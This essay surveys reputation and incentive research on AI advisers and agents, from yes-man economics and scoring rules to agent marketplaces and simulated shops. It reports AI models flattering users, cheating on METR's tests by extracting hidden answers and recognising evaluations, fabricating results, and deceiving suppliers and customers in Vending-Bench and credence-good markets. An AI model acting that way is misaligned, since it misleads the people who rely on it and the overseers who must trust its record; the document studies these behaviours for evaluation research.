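In companies, the audience is often a boss who also decides the adviser's pay. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies firms that want workers to put effort into gathering information but cannot measure its quality. A supervisor can compare a worker's report with her own opinion and reward a match. This bonus leads the worker to investigate more but report less honestly, because the worker has a reason to guess what the supervisor thinks and report something close to it.

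Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to keep its workers honest by dropping incentive pay altogether. Ewerhart and Schmitz disputed that the firm has to choose between the two. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they showed that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. The yes-man problem may therefore come from crude rewards rather than from incentive pay itself. A star rating from a user who can't check the work is a very crude reward.

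### When good advice looks like bad motives

The audience may doubt the adviser's motives as well as the adviser's competence, and then checking the facts may not be enough to protect honest advice. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) considered an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants but may look like someone with an agenda. In one of his examples, a client suspects his financial adviser of trying to offload surplus stock.

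Suppose that half of such advisers are honest and have information that is right 75% of the time, while the other half always say "buy". If an honest adviser recommends a stock and it does well, her reputation still falls. Honest advisers say "buy" for 75% of good stocks and biased ones say it for all of them, so the client's confidence that she is honest falls from 50% to 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%. If the stock does badly, his confidence falls to 20%. If she had said "don't buy", he would have been certain that she was honest, however the stock performed.

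An honest adviser may therefore advise against a stock she believes in so that the client will listen to her next time. Morris shows that if future advice matters enough compared with today's decision, today's advice carries no information. The client always learns how the stock performed, so checking outcomes more would not help.

Morris found that honest reporting can survive if the adviser's information is perfect, or if she can later prove what she knew at the time. Paying for correct advice is another solution, and a client who could commit to it in advance would generally do so. Concern for reputation can also restrain biased advisers and help the client identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the circumstances.

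*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a case in which concern for reputation destroys the whole value of a service. The example is a car mechanic, and *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets it out in detail. Half the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, while a bad one replaces every engine. Customers see which repairs the mechanic did in the past but not whether the cars needed them.

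A good mechanic can look like a bad one if many cars in a row happen to need new engines. Suppose customers will stop coming after 100 engine replacements in a row, he has done 99, and the next car really does need an engine. The right repair is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −2, so doing a tune-up instead leaves him 3 worse off today, but it proves that he is not the kind of mechanic who replaces every engine. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a future of correct repairs is worth 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is more than the 3 he loses, so he does the tune-up.

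The customer can work out that after 99 engines she will get a tune-up whatever her car needs, so she stays away. The mechanic now loses his business after 99 engines instead of 100, so once he has done 98 he has the same reason to do a needless tune-up on the next car. Wolitzky (2024) repeats this argument for smaller and smaller numbers of engines in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, until nobody hires the mechanic at all, even if bad mechanics are very rare.

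Real mechanics do find customers, so at least one of the model's assumptions must often be false. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, have long-run interests. Ely and colleagues add that the result no longer holds if enough mechanics do the right repair regardless of their reputation. With the payoffs above, more than a third is enough. But giving customers information about whether past repairs worked does not solve the problem unless that information is perfectly accurate. An AI agent that often has to recommend expensive but necessary work, such as replacing insecure software, could face the same suspicion.

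### Users who want comfort, and models that do not calculate

Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that the audience wants the truth. Some users want reassurance, and they may rate an agreeable answer highly even after learning that it was wrong. Checking answers does much less to discourage flattery of these users. Competition may even encourage it, since rival advisers can attract them by telling them what they like to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign of this in their paid tasks, where participants did not seek out the chatbot more often for decisions in which it reinforced their leanings, though people may behave differently when they ask about personal conflicts.

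The reputation models also assume an adviser who works out how each answer will affect its reputation. Language models agree with people even when no reputation is at stake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites measurements across seven model families in which models agreed with a user's wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it, as in "I believe the answer is X".

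*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) found something close to yes-man behaviour in models with no memory from one trial to the next. The researchers asked eight models, all since superseded by newer ones, whether a fictional company should cut spending on research or marketing. The chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if the company reached a profit target, and a cut would help it do so. When the company was about to miss the target, models that reported to the chief executive increased their recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget, compared with 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor.

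The gap between the two is only weakly significant (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test), and three of the eight models showed no significant response when they reported to the chief executive. A follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, gave clearer results. The increase was 12.2% when the bonus was the chief executive's own and 4.2% when it was another executive's. Nobody had told the models to favour their boss, and they had no future dealings with him.

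Training on people's ratings can produce agreement without any such calculation, in which case the theory describes what the ratings reward rather than how the model reasons. The theory may also understate the problem, because the 31% figure depends on users realising that advisers are slanting their answers and no longer giving them credit for agreement. If raters in the example went on expecting honesty and never checked, A would always earn the best rating, and an ordinary adviser trained on their ratings would learn never to say B.

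## Scoring agents on work that can be checked

An accuracy score doesn't depend on what raters expected to hear, but it needs work with a testable result, such as code that has to run or a forecast that can be checked against later events.

### From a finished task to a reputation

Two proposals from 2026 describe how a marketplace could build reputations from tested work, but neither includes results from a real market. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists what a person or an agent should weigh before handing off a task, including verifiability, meaning how hard and expensive it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who wrote it. For open-ended research, the buyer needs either an agent she has reason to trust or expensive supervision.

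Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, concentrate on the record-keeping for a market in software tasks. Their scheme would work like this:

1. The buyer defines success before the work starts, by stating what a verifier will examine, by what method, and what result counts as a pass.
2. The verifier applies that method to the finished work.
3. The system records the agent, the task, the method, the result and the time. It also records the strength of the method, since running a set of tests reveals more than an automatic scan of the code, and an expert who tries to break the program reveals more still. Later disputes and reversals go into the record too.
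4. Each agent has a separate record for each type of work, in which stronger and more recent checks count for more.
5. When a new job arrives, the marketplace ranks agents on the relevant record alone. It also uses that record to decide how much access an agent gets, how large a stake it must deposit and how closely to check its work.

Chishti and colleagues give the example of two agents competing to audit a program that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate in automated tests, but only automatic scanners have checked its ten security tasks. The second has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. The first agent would probably rank higher on a single overall score. But an agent that is good at fixing known bugs may still be poor at finding hidden vulnerabilities, so the second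 ranks higher for this job when each type of work is scored separately.

Separating the records leaves less evidence in each one. With 30 audits and an observed success rate of 85%, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 94%. The first agent's 500 debugging tasks give a narrower interval, 89% to 94%, but in this example debugging is the work that matters least for the job.

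Defining success in advance can also lock in the buyer's mistakes. Suppose she wrongly believes that her website is slow because of its database, and orders a faster database. An agent that delivers it passes every test, but the website stays slow. Tomašev and colleagues warn that sycophancy may make agents reluctant to challenge a request, and they want agents to question instructions that are ambiguous in context. An agent scored only on passing tests gets no credit for doing so. The problem may be common, since Botas and colleagues found that models defer more to a user's belief in tasks than in discussion.

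### Rewarding an honest probability

Pass-or-fail grading is a crude measure of advice, because a good adviser is often unsure. A scoring rule instead compares the probability the adviser stated with what happened. The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if false, so lower scores are better.

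Take an agent that believes a claim is 70% likely to be true. If it says 70%, it loses 0.3² = 0.09 when the claim is true and 0.7² = 0.49 when it is false, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it says 50%, it loses 0.25 either way. If it says 100%, it loses nothing when the claim is true and a full point when it is false, for an expected loss of 0.30. In general, an agent that believes p and says q can expect

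loss = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects the agent's real uncertainty, which the agent can't reduce by changing what it says. The second is zero only when the agent says exactly what it believes. Honesty therefore minimises the expected loss, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

The ordinary adviser in the earlier example had to choose between A and B even when it gave A a probability of 41%. Under the Brier score, it minimizes its expected loss by reporting 41%. Repeating the user's 80% would add about 0.15 to that loss.

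If the checker picks answers at random, the honest statement is the adviser's best one whether checks are frequent or rare, because halving the number of checks halves every expected loss. But an adviser that cares only about looking competent stays honest only if checks are frequent enough.

The advantage disappears if the agent also earns something for approval. *TessIndex* (2026), another proposed reputation system for agents, includes user ratings among its possible inputs, along with task success and verification outcomes. Suppose that a checker examines an answer with probability c and deducts the Brier loss, while approval adds w × q, where q is now the probability that the agent states for the user's own opinion. The agent then does best to say

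q = p + w / (2c)

Suppose w is 0.1, so that moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement earns a reward one tenth the size of the largest possible Brier loss. If the checker examines every answer, the adviser reports 46% instead of 41% and still favours B. If the checker examines one answer in four, the adviser reports 61% and sides with the user. So even a small reward for approval can outweigh an accuracy score when checks are rare.

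### Why right-or-wrong scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models ask for an answer without a probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this encourages models to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

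A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess loses no points and might earn one, so a model scores best by never answering "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses among four options and scores about 77 or 78, but gives more than 20 confident wrong answers. A marketplace that ranked agents by this score would send more work to the second model. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent tests gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software, and that the tenth gave partial credit.

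"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how sure it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is therefore 3 at a threshold of 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the 75% threshold, which does not fit its own formula.) At the 75% threshold, a model that is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2, so only the first should answer. Stating the threshold matters because a wrong answer about medicine does more harm than one about a film, and a model can adapt only if it is told which threshold applies.

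### Training on checked answers

The prospect of a better score gives an agent's owner a reason to improve the agent, but the model changes only if the owner acts, for example by using the score as a reward in training. Two studies from 2025 did this with small open models far weaker than today's leading systems.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model to give an answer and a confidence level. Rewarding it with the Brier score alone would have left a loophole, because a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. They closed it by adding a point for each correct answer. A model that has probability p of being right, and states p as its confidence, then has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p². It does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence.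 They proved that other proper scoring rules can work as well, provided the penalties have a limit. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes without limit, so an answer sure to be wrong can have a higher expected reward than the answer most likely to be correct.

Researchers compared this method with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed paragraphs the model needed from many of the questions. Accuracy was similar, at 62.1% with this method and 63.0% with ordinary training. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right, was 0.03 with this method and 0.37 with ordinary training.

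On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.40 for the untrained model. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large for anyone relying on the stated confidence. Instructing the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, helped little.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50% sure. The paper compared this reward with one that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The table gives the results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions, for which it could consult retrieved documents.

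| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Separate score for "I don't know" | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the highest accuracy, but the model almost never said it didn't know. The other reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the errors. This tradeoff was less attractive on harder questions. On a set that required several steps of reasoning, with no documents to consult, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6% and its wrong answers from 76.7% to 5.3%, and it declined about nine questions in ten. That may suit users who can look elsewhere, but not those who want a lead to follow up.

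Neither result shows that such rewards reduce sycophancy. The main experiments in both studies used questions in which no user expressed an opinion, and Naveed and Fain found that accuracy on neutral questions poorly predicts behaviour under pressure. A model could learn to state its confidence accurately when answering ordinary questions and still give in when a user objects.

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a model with either kind of reward and then measures its sycophancy. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines the reverse, how training a model to be sycophantic affects its calibration. The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train two copies of a model, one with a calibration reward and one without, and compare how often each abandons a correct answer after a user states a mistaken belief. They could then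 repeat the training with questions that include users' mistaken beliefs. The second version seems more likely to reduce sycophancy, because the model would lose points for agreeing with those users.

### When one error loses the customer

In a market, somebody also has to pay for checking. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models agents that buy answers from the companies behind large language models and resell them to users. An agent can put effort into verifying the answers, for example by comparing several models' outputs or asking a human expert. Users can't see this effort, but they notice every hallucination and leave the agent after the first one.

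More effort lowers the probability of a hallucination from its starting level h₀ to h₀ × exp(−βe), where e is the effort and β measures how well verification works. If effort e costs c(e), the agent has a reason to make it when

c(e) ≤ d × (h₀ − h) × V

Here d is the discount factor, h is the probability after verification, and V is the present value of the profit from keeping the customer. The condition has the same logic as the one for honest sellers. Skipping verification saves c(e) today but raises the chance of losing the customer by h₀ − h.

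In the paper's example, 20% of answers are hallucinations without verification, the discount factor is 0.95, β is 0.7, and the cost of effort is e²/8. One unit of effort then costs 0.125 and lowers the hallucination rate to about 10%. To make that effort worthwhile for the agent, the customer has to pay about 0.19 per period above the agent's costs, which is more than the verification itself costs.

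The main result is that agents put more effort into verification as the share of users for whom errors are costly rises, so agents serving lawyers or doctors should verify more and charge more. The proof holds the underlying language model fixed. When Iyidogan and Ozkes let agents choose between two models, the agents switch to a more expensive one that makes fewer mistakes once these users exceed 26% of the market. Their formulas imply that effort falls at the switch from about 1.4 to about 1.0. The hallucination rate still improves slightly, from about 7.4% to 6.6%, because the new model makes fewer mistakes before any checking. Scoring agents on how much checking they do would therefore be a mistake.

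In the example with the cheaper model, effort stops rising at about 1.97. Beyond roughly that level, verification would cost more than the less demanding users will pay, and Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that every agent offers everyone the same contract. They say the hallucination rate at that level is below 2%, but their stated parameters give about 5%.

The model uses no data from real agents, and its most generous assumption is that users notice every hallucination. If they noticed only one in ten, the profit needed to support one unit of effort would rise from 0.19 to about 0.78. The price would then be 0.95 per period, but the service would be worth only about 0.75 to the less demanding users, so they would not buy it. The threat of losing customers therefore motivates an agent to verify its work only where users can recognise errors themselves, which is where they need its verification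 least.

### Unchecked work and easy work

An agent can also choose where to be careful. In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, it decides how much effort to make in each period, so if it could tell in advance which mistakes would go unnoticed, it would make no effort to prevent them. Its record would stay clean, because only the checked work would enter it. Unpredictable checks are a partial defence, since the agent then has to treat every task as one that might be checked.

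Some work is hard to check. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most AI benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified results. In real workplaces, the goal may change during a project, and people may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' own work than benchmark results suggest. If he is right, a record built on easily tested tasks will overstate how reliable an agent is on messier ones.

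Agents may also seek out tasks that make them look good. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that agents can take on particular jobs, enter benchmark tests or obtain certificates to improve their reputations. For example, an agent that succeeds at 95% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones has an overall success rate of 89.5% if it takes nine easy jobs for every hard one. A better agent, which succeeds at 99% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, has a rate of only 79.5% if it takes equal numbers of each.

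Proper scoring rules also give worse scores to agents who take harder questions. An honest adviser who is 95% sure of each answer has an expected Brier loss of about 0.05, compared with 0.21 for an equally honest adviser who answers questions on which nobody could be more than 70% sure. Keeping separate records for debugging and security helps only a little, because some bugs are much harder to fix than others. The comparison would be fairer if the agents did the same tasks, or if the marketplace assigned jobs at random within each type.

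### Passing the test without doing the work

Even a demanding test can mislead if the agent finds a way to pass without doing the task. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

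METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to raise its result. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

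The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the figures robust. The test was also near the limit of what it could measure, because only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

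A marketplace that only counted passed tests would in effect have used the highest figure. METR's usual rule seems better for a reputation score, which should lower an agent's standing for cheating whether or not it could have done the work honestly. But the rule applies only to cheating that somebody detects. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, which most buyers of an agent's services can't do. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own documentation cases of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results.

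METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation it was in. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently on work that nobody checks, and its good record on tests would then be a poor guide to its other conduct. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring could also catch worse behaviour. METR warns that it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection.

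Chishti and colleagues recommend generating new test tasks continually, so that agents can't prepare for a fixed set. They also suggest judging a verification method by how well it holds up when agents repeatedly try to beat it. Keeping the tests secret is not enough, because agents may try to uncover them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

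## What AI sellers do when they compete for buyers

In an ordinary market, nobody scores a seller's claims. The seller earns money when a buyer chooses it, and a false claim may help it get chosen. Nearly all the evidence on how AI sellers respond to this incentive comes from simulations.

### Training a model to sell

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. They instructed the models to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". For each of 1,024 products, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the customers using short biographies, some of which described film characters.

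El and Zou compared two training methods. In the first, they fine-tuned the model on the pitch that most customers chose, together with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. In the second, the model also learned to predict what each customer would think of the two pitches. Neither method checked whether a pitch was true.

They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, using GPT-4o to judge deception. They asked it, in language borrowed from American consumer law, whether each pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive practices. This is an indirect way to check whether a pitch is false, but GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 pitches. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After the first kind of training, the pitch praised its "high-quality materials", and after the second it promised soft,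 flexible silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before training | Deceptive pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and customers' thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and customers' thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

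El and Zou summarise the result as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures describe Llama, but they come from different training methods. The first method beat an even split by 6.3 percentage points and increased deceptive pitches by only 5.7%. The second increased deceptive pitches by 14.0% in relative terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand.

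That increase also comes mostly from one low reading for the untrained model. El and Zou averaged three rounds of judging by GPT-4o, which found deception in 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the trained model's pitches, and in 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained model's.

Better evidence comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the simulated customers had only an age, a sex, an income and a few other details. With the second method, Llama won 57.1% of contests, and the share of its pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. All three measurements for the trained model were higher than any for the untrained one. Deception rose in all eight combinations of model, method and customer set, though several of the increases were smaller than the variation between measurements. Training on sales probably makes these models somewhat more deceptive.

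Deception explains little of the extra sales, however. If each additional deceptive pitch in the first Llama experiment had turned an even chance of winning into a certain win, deception would have accounted for less than 0.2 of the roughly six percentage points gained. Most of the advantage came from pitches that GPT-4o rated acceptable, so a company could probably discard the deceptive ones and keep most of its sales. El and Zou suggest using a judge like GPT-4o during training, but warn that no single judge will catch every kind of misconduct. At present, little seems to stop a company from training without one. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's safety checks blocked training on election speeches but allowed it on sales pitches.

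In a survey of 38 people covering 49 products, respondents also preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). They never bought or used the products, so, like the simulated customers, they had no chance to discover a false claim, complain or shop elsewhere. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise fabrication. In their experiment, the seller learned only from first sales to strangers, where reputation has the least effect.

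### Shops run by current models

More recent tests use much stronger models and do not train them on sales. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The web page *Andon Labs*, which summarises part of Anthropic's safety documentation, says the instructions for one Arena test threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

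Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that in these tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had engaged in practices that included lying about paying refunds. According to the website Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of the year. It also got a 40% discount from a supplier after falsely claiming to be a loyal customer that bought from no one else. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, but less often, and Andon Labs did not see the other practices. It also earned less than Opus 4.7.

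The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then paid customers just $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

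Models from several developers have this problem. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026), all three models deceived suppliers, though none fixed prices. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol, from OpenAI, kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7, from xAI, adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

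It is hard to tell whether the dishonesty raised profits, because the models differ in many other ways. Fable 5 lied and colluded but earned less than Opus 4.7, and in the Arena it finished behind both Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and turned $500 into an average of $14,428, well ahead of Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5. A more informative experiment would run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest, and include customers who remember how it treated them.

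Andon Labs mostly reports striking examples from a handful of runs, so its posts don't show how often a given model lies. Most of the victims were suppliers, and only the refund cases come close to deceiving buyers. The models may also behave differently when they know that nobody will get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". There isn't yet enough evidence from real shops to tell, because AI agents have sold so little. Several of the online businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI models start companies and try to make a profit, had made four sales or fewer and were losing money.

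### A market where the seller knows more

Repeat buyers might restrain sellers who would otherwise cheat. Erlei and Meub (2026) tested this in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, since superseded, as both sellers and buyers of a credence good. They took the design from an experiment with human participants that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011.

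Four experts compete for four consumers. In each round, every consumer has either a large problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. A large treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while a small treatment costs $2 and solves only a small problem. The consumer gains $10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, but pays the expert in both cases. She can also stay out of the market and receive $1.60.

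Experts announce a price for each treatment before the consumers choose. Suppose one charges $4 for the small treatment and $8 for the large one, so that honest work earns it $2 either way. It can cheat in three ways:

- Under-treatment means giving the small treatment for a large problem, which remains unsolved.
- Over-treatment means giving the large treatment for a small problem. The treatment works, but $4 of the cost is wasted.
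- Overcharging means giving the small treatment and billing for the large one.

An expert who under-treats a consumer and also overcharges her earns $6 instead of $2. But the consumer will know immediately that the expert under-treated her, because her problem will remain unsolved and the large treatment always works. If her problem is solved, she can't tell whether the problem was large or small, or which treatment she received, so she can't detect overcharging or over-treatment.

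Each market lasted 16 rounds, and all the agents knew this. In theory, a known ending makes reputation useless. In round 16 the expert has no future business to protect, so a self-interested expert cheats. Consumers expect this however well the expert has behaved, so good behaviour in round 15 can't win their trust for round 16, and the expert cheats in round 15 as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. This reasoning would fail if there were always some chance of another round, because the expert would always have possible future business to protect.

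Consumers can still gain from trading with an expert who always cheats if the price is low enough. The small treatment solves half of all problems, so it is worth $5 on average. Experts could set only whole-dollar prices, so the most consumers should pay is $3, which leaves them $2. A price of $4 would leave them $1, less than the $1.60 they get by staying out. In theory, competition should bring the price down to $3. The eight agents would then earn a total of $12 per round, half of the $24 that honest treatment would produce.

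### When buyers can recognise the seller

In half of these repeated markets, the experts kept the same names, and in the other half Erlei and Meub shuffled the names every round. Each consumer had a record of her own past choices, prices and earnings but learned nothing about how experts had treated anyone else, so reputation was private, unlike the public scores on eBay.

Erlei and Meub also varied the experts' instructions. "Default" experts were given no objective, "self-interested" experts were told to maximise their own earnings, "fair" experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, and "efficient" experts to maximise the two sides' combined earnings. Each combination of instructions and naming ran in 15 markets. The table shows averages, first with shuffled names and then with permanent ones. Under-treatment is given as a share of large problems, and the first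 row comes from the 2011 experiment.

| Experts | Under-treatment | Overcharging | Earnings per consumer per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 73% → 64% | 79% → 62% | $1.21 → $0.94 |
| Default | 99.8% → 87% | 62% → 100% | $1.61 → $2.87 |
| Self-interested | 100% → 100% | 99% → 95% | $2.50 → $0.87 |
| Fair | 2% → 5% | 4% → 21% | $5.55 → $4.42 |
| Efficient | 6% → 3% | 7% → 7% | $6.23 → $6.42 |

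When the experts were instructed to be self-interested, permanent names reduced the four consumers' total earnings over 16 rounds from $160 to $55, about half the $102 they would have made by never buying anything. When the experts had default instructions, permanent names raised consumers' earnings from $103 to $184. Both differences are highly significant in the paper's tests.

Much of this contrast seems to have little to do with reputation. Self-interested experts gave the small treatment almost every time, so a purchase worked only if the consumer's problem was small. The published averages imply that about 69% of purchases from these experts were for small problems when names were shuffled, and about 47% when names were permanent. Consumers didn't know which problem they had, so recognising an expert could not have helped them buy when their problem was small. The averages don't show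 what caused the difference between the two percentages.

A rough correction keeps the prices, the experts' conduct and the number of purchases the same but assumes that half the problems were small. With self-interested experts, consumers would then have earned about $79 when names were shuffled and $67 when they were permanent. With default experts, they would have earned about $40 with shuffled names and $70 with permanent ones. On these figures, permanent names made little difference when experts were self-interested and helped moderately when they were default. In all four cases, consumers would have earned more by staying out of the market.

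The table's figures on conduct are more informative because they depend less on who had which problem. Permanent names did nothing to stop under-treatment by self-interested experts, and default experts still under-treated 87% of consumers with large problems. Overcharging by default experts appears to have risen sharply with permanent names, but only among the experts that consumers chose. Erlei and Meub also asked every expert how it would treat every consumer, including those who went elsewhere, and by that measure overcharging was about two percentage points lower with permanent names.

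Erlei and Meub attribute the persistent fraud to the consumers, who looked for low prices and did not punish experts for cheating. Once prices had fallen far enough, GPT-5.1 consumers kept buying even as they lost money. An expert with any customers served about three of the four consumers on average, roughly twice as many as in the human markets, so it had a lot of business to lose. Yet many consumers went back to an expert even though they could see that it had cheated them, which Klein and Leffler assumed buyers would not do.

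Because GPT-5.1 consumers always chose the cheapest offer, prices were also too low for honest service to be profitable. When default experts with permanent names made a sale, they charged about $2.30 for the small treatment and $4.70 for the large one. The large treatment costs $6 to provide, so an expert that gave the right treatment and charged the right price would have lost about $0.50 per consumer.

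Buying agents might do better if their owners told them to record the result of every purchase, leave a seller after the first failure and distrust any price below the cost of doing the job properly. Erlei and Meub did not test such instructions or public reputation. Public reputation might help buying agents avoid sellers that had cheated others, or it might be useless to agents that ignore their own bad experiences.

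### What reduced the fraud

People responded to permanent names more consistently than GPT-5.1 did. In the 2011 experiment, permanent names reduced both under-treatment and overcharging, although prices rose and consumers earned slightly less. Consumers benefited most when they could also see which treatment they had received, which made overcharging impossible. Under that rule, permanent names reduced under-treatment from 53% to 36% compared with shuffled names. Default and self-interested GPT-5.1 experts under-treated at least 97% of consumers with large problems under the same rule.

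Seeing the treatment should help consumers because they can then infer an expert's incentives from its prices. An expert that charges $3 for the small treatment and $7 for the large one earns $1 from either, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. If it charges $3 and $5, it loses $1 on every large treatment, so a consumer should expect the small one whatever her problem. GPT-5.1 consumers ignored this difference and bought from default experts that charged, on average, close to $3 and $5.

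Liability for results worked much better. Erlei and Meub tested a rule that the expert had to solve the consumer's problem, running 50 single-round markets for each set of instructions. Under-treatment disappeared and every consumer bought. Without this rule or any way to see the treatment, consumers in single-round markets almost never bought unless experts were instructed to maximise combined earnings. Default and self-interested experts still overcharged when liable, typically charging $8 for either treatment. That left consumers with $2 and gave experts $4 on average, so the fraud shifted money from consumers to experts without reducing their combined earnings.

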